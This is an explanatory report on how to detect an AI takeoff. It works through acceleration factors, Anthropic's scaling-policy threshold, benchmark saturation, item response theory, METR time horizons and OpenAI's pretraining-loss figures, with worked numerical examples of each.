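# Monitoring an AI Takeoff: Which Indicators to Watch and How to Keep Selective Disclosure from Distorting Them

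## What is an AI takeoff, and why decide in advance how to watch for one?

An AI takeoff is a period in which progress in artificial intelligence speeds up sharply, mainly because AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. The effects appear first in research and later in the economy. The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and predicted an "intelligence explosion".

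Later writers have defined a takeoff differently. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Under an older convention, forecasters call a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

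The choice of definition matters to anyone who wants to notice a takeoff while it is under way. By the output definition, a takeoff could be far along inside a few companies before the statistics changed at all. Watching for one therefore means choosing indicators, preferably ones that change early. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly because it should change if a takeoff has begun.

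### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of AI capability is what the best systems can do on a given date, and the rate is how much that level rises in a year. A takeoff is a change in the rate. A capability index gives each model a single score, which statisticians estimate from its results on many tests. Suppose the best score is 100, then 115 a year later, then 145 a year after that. It rose 15 points in the first year, which serves as the baseline, and 30 in the second. The acceleration factor is the present rate divided by the baseline rate, which here is 30/15 = 2.

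Record scores are poor evidence of acceleration. If the last score had been 120, the newest model would still have set a record, even though the acceleration factor would have been one third. A change in rate is also harder to measure than a level, because it takes at least three scores and their errors combine. If each of the three scores above could be off by 5 points up or down, the true factor could be anywhere from 0.8 to 8.

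Many measures of AI multiply from year to year, so their rate of progress is best measured by the growth of their logarithm. On an ordinary scale, even steady growth of this kind looks like acceleration. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives an example. Suppose that in a baseline year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress then means roughly 81-fold growth in a year, because two baseline years would give 9 × 9. The same arithmetic applies to the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* found that this length doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, compared with an original estimate of seven months. That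 is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold, or an acceleration factor of 2.

The best-known current estimate for a whole company is also a factor of about 2. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

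### From spending to economic output

A takeoff would proceed through a chain of causes, starting with spending on chips, data centers and staff. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) traces AI progress to two inputs, more computing power and better software, and spending raises both. Spending is the earliest signal in the chain because chip plants and data centers take years to build. But rising spending also contributed to the steady progress of the baseline years, so a further rise would show that companies expect returns without showing whether AI has begun to speed up AI development.

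The next link is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development. A takeoff in the strict sense would start here, and outsiders see least here because companies use new models internally before releasing them. It is uncertain how strongly this link affects the next. Speeding up researchers speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas, and much of a model's improvement comes from using more computing power in training. Using a rough model, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that research labor would have to speed up four to nine times to double the pace of overall progress. Employees could therefore report large gains in their own work well before the acceleration factor rose much.

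The next stage is better models, which researchers track with benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. People disagree about whether benchmark scores are early or late indicators because they measure from different events. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counts benchmarks as possible leading indicators because a model has a capability before anyone adopts it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is over. Benchmarks can therefore give a warning to someone worried about jobs, but someone who must decide whether a laboratory should slow its research learns from them only about work already done.

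Adoption by businesses and the public comes after that, and changes in economic output come last. How much later is disputed. Some participants at the CSET workshop thought it self-evident that AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other work. Others expected it to need fresh data for each new field, or slow rounds of real-world trial and error. If the second group is right, automation inside the companies will come well before large effects outside, which could give governments time to respond. On either view, output figures are better for confirming a takeoff than for warning of one.

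### Recursive self-improvement, and what might stall it

Better models can do more of the research that produces the next models. When each round makes the following one faster, the process is called recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to a system that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses it more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. It adds that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable.

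Whether the loop speeds up or dies down depends in part on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Economists account for this with a quantity r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress fades if r is below 1, because each advance adds less research capacity than the next one requires. Progress holds steady if r is exactly 1 and accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, though they stress that the data are thin. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

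Several bottlenecks could slow or stop an intelligence explosion. Experiments need computing power, and if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available suggest that software advances alone cannot sustain an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they must. A training run can also take three months or more, even if a very capable AI planned it. And some tasks may resist automation, which would limit how much research could speed up overall, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI reduced 80% of the research work to no time at all and people still did the other 20% at the old speed, research would become five times faster and then stop gaining speed. Because such a stall would follow a very large speedup, an observer could not tell from the speedup alone whether a stall or an explosion would come next.

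### The parts of a monitoring rule

A monitoring rule states in advance what to measure and what to do about the result. It needs seven parts, and the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has nearly all of them. Under that policy, automated AI research reaches a critical threshold if models could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress passes a set level. The table breaks down the rule about pace.

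| Part | What it settles | In the 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to measure | Aggregate AI capabilities |
| Source | Who measures, with which data | The company, with outside review of its risk reports in some cases |
| Baseline | The comparison | Both the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has observed without them over at least three model generations |
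| Test | What evidence counts | The company observes or expects the faster pace, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it |
| Threshold | How large a change counts | Double the baseline: two years' progress in one |
| Response | What follows | Logs of all critical AI development work, ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, published risk reports |
| Revision date | When the rule may change | No fixed interval; five versions took effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026 |

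The baseline is the most careful part of the definition. It uses the fastest extended rate, so a merely good year doesn't count as a takeoff, and the attribution test similarly excludes a year in which the company just bought more chips. The looser parts have already caused trouble. The definition doesn't specify an index for "aggregate capabilities." The words "observe or expect" let Anthropic determine in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, and, as Zinner notes, the public has too little of the forecasting evidence to check that basis. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July. The loose wording can be defended, though, because a rule that required observed results would trigger late, for the same reason that benchmarks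 lag research.

### Why fix the rule beforehand

One reason to decide in advance is that, as Chan and colleagues argue, progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for ordinary policymaking, so governments must prepare their responses beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives. The other reason is how people interpret evidence, and the clearest account of this comes from the CSET workshop.

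Participants with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people in every domain, while the other expected slower progress that levels off with AI still short of people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues found that each camp relied on assumptions that let it dismiss contrary evidence as temporary.

The first example is computer use. At the time, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, which almost any office worker can do. Someone who expects slow progress can see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, and so as a real bottleneck. Someone who expects fast progress can blame the software tools that connect the model to the screen. On this view, better tools would quickly bring performance up to the model's underlying ability, and the apparent bottleneck would become a source of sudden growth.

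The other example runs the opposite way. AI systems were automating a rising share of research tasks, and the fast camp reads this as momentum, since each automated task speeds up work on automating the rest. The slow camp can reply that these tasks are a biased sample because they are unusually easy to delineate, describe and assess. If so, rapid progress through them only means that AI will sooner reach the tasks that are hard to automate. Data on the automated tasks cannot settle this dispute, which is about the tasks that remain.

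The workshop sketched four possible futures. In the first, automation compounds into explosive progress. In the second, research becomes ever more automated but yields too little to keep capabilities climbing. In the third, tasks that are hard to automate keep the pace manageable. In the fourth, people keep finding new kinds of work that progress requires and AI cannot yet do. All four begin with AI taking over a growing share of research, so an early rise in that share isn't evidence for one over the others, though people who expect each outcome will be tempted to cite it as support.

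A rule written beforehand makes that harder. If poor tools explain the failures at computer use, scores should jump once the tools improve, and those who believe this can name the test, the tools and a date by which they would concede if scores had not jumped. If tidy tasks are a biased sample, the success rate on them should be much higher than on messy tasks, which have vague instructions, vast context and no easy definition of done. The slow camp can state in advance how narrow that gap would have to become before it changed its mind. Either side may still produce an excuse when the date arrives, but the excuse would contradict what it had written.

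This does not guarantee a warning. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to either detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. Full automation requires AI to handle the hardest parts of research, such as setting direction and choosing among ideas, and there may be little data on those until shortly before full automation happens. A bottleneck that has not appeared may not exist, or it may not have started to slow progress yet. A rule can still tie a response to the measured pace of progress, which the camps can accept without agreeing on what comes next. If progress doubles in speed, there is half as much time to prepare for any given capability, whether or not progress later levels off.

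The workshop participants still agreed that better data would be highly valuable, and the report proposes a list of measures to collect. Better data would be valuable partly because so little exists now. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer, and existing benchmarks cover only the lower levels of research work. Tracking how quickly AI advances from engineering to running experiments to proposing ideas would give an imperfect indication of when it might reach the highest level. The report also describes a scenario in which research accelerates enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act outside the company. Even insiders can fail to notice an acceleration as it happens. Zinner found that Anthropic acknowledged, in a prospectus amended on November 2, 2026, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration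 in its own development until after it had occurred.

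## Can benchmark scores show that AI progress is speeding up?

Benchmark scores are the fullest public record of what AI models can do, and outsiders can produce many of them without a company's cooperation. They clearly show that models are improving. It is much harder to tell whether the improvement has sped up, because the answer depends on which tests an analyst chooses and which date they use to divide the record into "before" and "after".

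### Why one test cannot measure the pace

On a typical benchmark, scores start near zero, climb steeply and then flatten out near the top (saturation). How fast a score rises in a given year therefore depends largely on where models are on that curve. The invented figures below show ability rising steadily by ten points a year and the scores this would produce on two tests.

| Year | Ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
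|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 12% | 1% |
| 2 | 120 | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 130 | 50% | 5% |
| 4 | 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 5 | 150 | 88% | 27% |
| 6 | 160 | 95% | 50% |
| 7 | 170 | 98% | 73% |

The pace of AI progress never changed, but annual gains shrank from 23 percentage points to 3 on the easier test and grew from 1 point to 23 on the harder one. An observer with only one of the tests might announce that progress had stalled or that a takeoff had begun, depending on which test it was.

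The highest achievable score is also hard to determine, since faulty questions can make a perfect score impossible. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, two months after Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.8%. A commenter in the forum thread *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* converted the two scores into lengths of human work and got an increase from 6 hours to 34. But the commenter had never published the method because nobody knew the highest achievable score, and without it the converted figures "could really be anything."

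Moving to a harder test solves the saturation problem but starts a new series of scores that can't be directly compared with the old one. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that tests hard enough for the models of 2027 do not exist yet. Tracking the pace of progress over several years therefore requires some way to link old tests to new ones.

### Joining many tests on one scale

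The best-known attempt is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put the number at 37 in spring 2026. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Its central formula gives the chance that a model succeeds on a test:

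chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is a slope that measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The table above uses this formula with a slope of 0.1 and difficulties of 130 and 160. A model with an ability of 150 is 20 points above the easier test, so a(θ − b) is 0.1 × 20 = 2, and its expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%.

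Only the scores are observed, so statisticians estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty and slope together, by finding the values that best reproduce the scores. Models that took more than one test make it possible to put the tests on a common scale. Suppose both slopes are 0.1 and one model scores 88% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. Its ability must be 20 points above the easier test's difficulty and 10 points below the harder test's, so the two difficulties are 30 points apart. A newer model that took only the harder test can then go on the same scale as an old one that took only the easier test.

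The formula doesn't determine the zero of this scale or the size of a point, so someone has to choose them. Epoch AI assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5 (*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, 2026). This is like setting the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, except that each additional degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like this. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

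If the best scores in three successive years are 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. But if the second ten-point gain represented twice as much improvement as the first, progress would have doubled in speed, and no one could tell from the scores alone. The scores also depend on an assumed logistic curve, and a different curve would widen the gaps between some scores and narrow others.

An overall score also depends on which tests it includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software tests alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry had found in May 2026 that most generations of Claude do better on software, and worse on math, than their overall score suggests. An index with more software tests would therefore tend to rank Anthropic's models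 higher.

Saturation also causes a subtler problem when a model scores 100%. The logistic curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so a perfect score would imply infinite ability, and the analyst has to substitute a slightly lower one. On the easier test above, substituting 99% would put a model 46 points above the test's difficulty, while 99.9% would put it 69 points above. Tim H (2026) pointed out in November, in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, that other tests in an index reduce this effect but do not remove it. Epoch had just adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to give better-justified ranges for each score.

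### Measuring capability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon replaces arbitrary points with a familiar unit, the time people take to complete a task. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade, then pays skilled professionals to complete them as quickly as possible. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counted 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and relied on an expert's estimate.

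Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), slightly rearranged, the curve is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. With h at 4 hours and β at 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 1-hour task, 50% on a 4-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 1 hour. If β were 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be 4 hours, but the 80% horizon would drop to 15 minutes.

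A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon may also be much more or less than 50% likely to succeed at a particular four-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human timings come from people new to each project, so a company's own experienced staff would probably need less time.

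METR measures pace by plotting the time horizon of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where the slope gives the doubling time. A rise from 2 hours to 8 hours in a year is two doublings, or one every six months. The result depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The result also depends on the tasks used. With the enlarged task set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196.

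The doubling time is still more reliable than the horizons used to calculate it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic timing error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, growth from 2 hours to 8 becomes growth from 4.6 hours to 18.4, which is still two doublings. But if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and distort the doubling time, and this check could miss it.

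Measuring tasks in hours does not give equal units of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Growth from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. When models reach a range where difficulty barely rises with task length, the chart can show a burst of progress that is due more to the choice of tasks than to improvement in the models.

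### When models outgrow the tasks

Estimating a model's 50% time horizon well requires many tasks that the model fails about half the time. By early 2026, METR was running out of them. Its longest task took people 30 hours, and only 31 tasks took 8 hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The second interval lies entirely within the first, so we can't tell from these estimates whether Mythos was a huge advance on Opus 4.6 or a small one.

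Near the upper end of the task set, the estimate also depends heavily on choices that have little to do with long tasks. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to count every task under 15 minutes as a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon to about 7 hours, and a handful of research tasks caused most of that drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

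Other test sets have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measured what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and the model scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks. The evaluators added ten imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks to get a rough estimate, so part of the curve is based on guesses.

METR added no new models to its chart between May 2026 and November 20, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* found nearly the same doubling time, 3.5 months, for models from 2024 and 2025. If progress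 on these tasks had doubled in speed, the doubling time would have fallen below two months. However, a trend line fitted across several years responds slowly and could hide a change that began in mid-2026.

METR also tested models' judgment in its update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A steep trend on tasks with checkable answers may therefore overstate how quickly AI is becoming able to do research.

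Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this objection with data on real work inside two companies. The 80%-success horizons extrapolated from capability index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios concern the level of capability, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much tidier than ordinary work. Naam's more important finding about pace is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether progress is speeding up, but more comparisons of this kind could.

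Longer tasks will not solve the problem permanently, because people must complete them first. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* suggests that next year METR may be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times more productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

### The acceleration of 2024

The clearest acceleration in the public data came in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best models gained about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a smaller acceleration in the time horizon, of 40%, in October 2024.

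If you try enough curves, you can usually find one that bends upward, so Epoch AI compared eight curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted better than a single one. One line was for ordinary models and the other for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test supports a speedup but doesn't establish how large it is.

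The fourth measure, an index built from a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change could have gone undetected. Still, all three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and math, where computers can check answers and companies can train on the results.

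Lewis is more doubtful because people build benchmarks with existing models in mind. The index and the time horizon may therefore share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 may not be independent evidence. Epoch's forecasting test makes it less likely that the bend in the scores is due to chance, but it cannot rule out Lewis's explanation, because a flaw in the tests would also affect the later data.

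### Where to put the break

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch index, which includes internal benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that it contains more coding and other multi-step tasks. In April 2026 Anthropic used it to check whether Mythos Preview had broken the company's trend, and the answer depended on which earlier model marked the start of the new period.

| Start of the new period | Points a year before | Points a year after | Acceleration factor |
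|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The baselines are almost identical, so the difference comes almost entirely from the later period. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview came out only two months apart, so a 2-point error in the newest score changes the annual rate by 12 points. Over a full year, the same error would change the rate by 2 points. Errors of that size are normal. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on the public index, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

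With a threshold of double the baseline, like the one in Anthropic's policy, the first row would fall just short and the second would pass easily. Anyone who chooses the break after seeing a jump can place it just before the jump and get the largest possible factor. A monitoring rule can prevent this by fixing the baseline period in advance and requiring a minimum length of time, or number of models, after the break. Publishing the results for several breaks, as Anthropic did here, at least shows readers how much the choice matters.

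### What could explain the jump

One explanation for the jump is an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which Todd takes as a sign that it was about five times larger. A company that scales up this much at once makes progress earlier than it otherwise would have, and its next models should then improve at the old rate from a higher starting point. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the earlier trend, as one would expect if the jump was specific to one large model. However, it came too soon to show whether Mythos had sped up later research.

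Another possibility is that Anthropic had tuned its models to the kinds of tasks in its own index. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend in the public index, which seems to support this. But those estimates started from Anthropic's scores and converted them to the public scale, as a reader of Todd's article objected, so they are not an independent measurement. A better test would use private tasks that the company had never seen and kinds of work that it had not trained for. If tuning explains the jump, the gains should be much smaller there. (Companies can also raise published scores by testing many variants in private and releasing the best.)

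If the trend had changed lastingly, successive models would score further and further above the old trend line, on outside tests as well as the company's own. That pattern alone would not show that AI had caused the speedup. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos to human research, done without significant help from AI.

Telling a one-time jump in scores from a lasting change in pace takes time. Suppose scores normally rise 15 points a year. After six months, a one-time jump of 5 points followed by normal progress gives a total gain of 12.5 points, while a doubled pace gives 15. That 2.5-point gap is smaller than the usual error in a score. After a year the gains are 20 and 30 points, and the 10-point gap is easy to see.

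By November, Anthropic's index had more data, and METR used it in the assessment that found progress at the company to be about twice as fast as before. Globaia explains that the trend was steeper than the one Anthropic had published mainly because it included newer unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no later speedup, but it is much less decisive about how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from faster progress afterward. In dprkay's version, the later speedup is below a threshold of two.

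### The public index in November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, set a record of 174 on the public index, beating Astra's 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was higher than the trend among pre-Astra reasoning models would have predicted, but cautioned that it was "just one data point."

Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, so the gain over a little less than a year was about 20 points, or 16 to 22 allowing for the error in the older score alone. The acceleration factor is about 1.3 compared with the 15 points a year that followed the 2024 speedup, and about 2.5 compared with the 8 points a year before it. Both factors are rough because they depend on two models and Epoch revises its scores. Astra's score, for example, was 166 in Lee's breakdown and 169 in November. The factors also leave out anything companies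 have not released.

The next year of scores should be more informative. If Fable 5.2's score was a one-off jump and progress returns to 15 points a year, the best public model should score about 189 in November 2027. At double that pace, it would score about 204, provided Epoch can still find tests hard enough to distinguish the two scores.

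## Does a model's loss in pretraining give a better measure of pace?

Pretraining loss avoids some of the problems of benchmarks. In pretraining, a company trains a language model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly the resulting "base model" predicts text it has not seen. The same test text can be used for years, and nobody has to keep writing harder questions.

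Leading companies rarely disclosed these figures before November 2026, when OpenAI published its series. Anthropic followed twelve days later. OpenAI's figures show a much sharper acceleration than any benchmark trend, but they may exaggerate how much overall AI progress has sped up.

### From probabilities to perplexity

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

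loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, which is e^1.39 = 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

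### Converting loss into computing power

Loss falls predictably as companies use more computing power, larger models and more data. As Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, the relationship follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For computing power alone, its simplest form is:

L = k × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. Rearranging the formula shows how much more computing power would produce a given fall in loss:

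C₂/C₁ = (L₁/L₂)^(1/α)

If α is 0.05, for example, cutting the loss from 1.0 to 0.9 requires about 8 times as much computing power. The next cut, to 0.8, multiplies the requirement by another 10.5, and the cut to 0.7 by another 14. If a company multiplied its computing power by the same factor every year and changed nothing else, its loss would fall more slowly each year, so steady scaling alone could not explain a loss that falls faster each year.

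A company can also lower its loss with better algorithms or data, so the converted figure is the computing power it would have needed without them. This figure is very sensitive to α. A fall in loss from 0.9 to 0.8 equals a 5-fold increase in computing power if α is 0.07 and a 51-fold increase if α is 0.03. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a further difficulty, that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In its invented example, one method is worth 1.1 times the computing power in a small run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times larger, so no single conversion factor would be right for both.

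### OpenAI's record

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in prediction is central to understanding progress in AI. The essay gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that was held out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. That is a drop in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1.

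Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came in a short period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began falling again with GPT-5.3.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR. They plotted loss against each model's release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

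Converting the two slopes into computing power makes the acceleration slightly larger. A year at the old pace would lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.858, and a year at the new pace would lower it to 0.724. With an α of 0.05, those falls are equivalent to 1.7-fold and 50-fold increases in computing power. Dividing the logarithm of the second increase by that of the first gives an acceleration factor of 7.7. The value of α strongly affects both increases but not the factor, because it cancels out in the division.

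The size of the factor depends much more on the baseline. Loss had hardly been falling, so a small change in the earlier slope changes the factor a lot. With a baseline of 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would be about 5. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10, depending on how one fits the trend.

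### Is the test itself reliable?

OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that it is, but points out that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for the change.

Suppose a model's loss on a 1,000-token file averages 0.90 per token, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer divides the same file into 900 longer tokens and the total stays at 900, the loss per token rises to 1.00, although the model predicts the file just as well. If uncorrected, such a change would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and so exaggerate the later acceleration. Reporting loss per character would avoid the problem.

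The age of the test text matters too. AI now writes much of the code at leading companies, and models may predict such code more easily because it resembles text they trained on. Suppose a model's loss is 0.90 on code written by people and 0.60 on code written by AI. If the AI-written share of the test rose from zero to 30%, the loss would fall to 0.81 even if the model hadn't improved. That drop is about as large as the fall in OpenAI's loss over four years at the old pace.

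Cotra, Denain and Cunningham describe the text as fixed, so a gradual change of this kind cannot explain the acceleration. But a fixed text could still favor newer models if OpenAI chose it recently, because it might contain AI-written code or refer to software that did not exist when the company trained its older models. The Rupture Brief reports that the test has used internal code from GPT-3.5 on. This would fit a text from around 2022, before AI wrote much of the company's code, but OpenAI could also have tested its old models on a newer text. The date when OpenAI chose the text would settle the question.

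### What might have caused the acceleration

Even if the acceleration is real, it could be a recovery from a slump. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in similar terms. The company could then have used the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime for several larger training runs in quick succession.

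The timing supports gw's view that AI need not have caused the break. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so the research behind a model released in February or March must mostly date from 2025 or earlier. AI could have contributed more to later models. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the old ideas and spare computing power, but if AI is speeding up the research, the fast pace should continue or increase.

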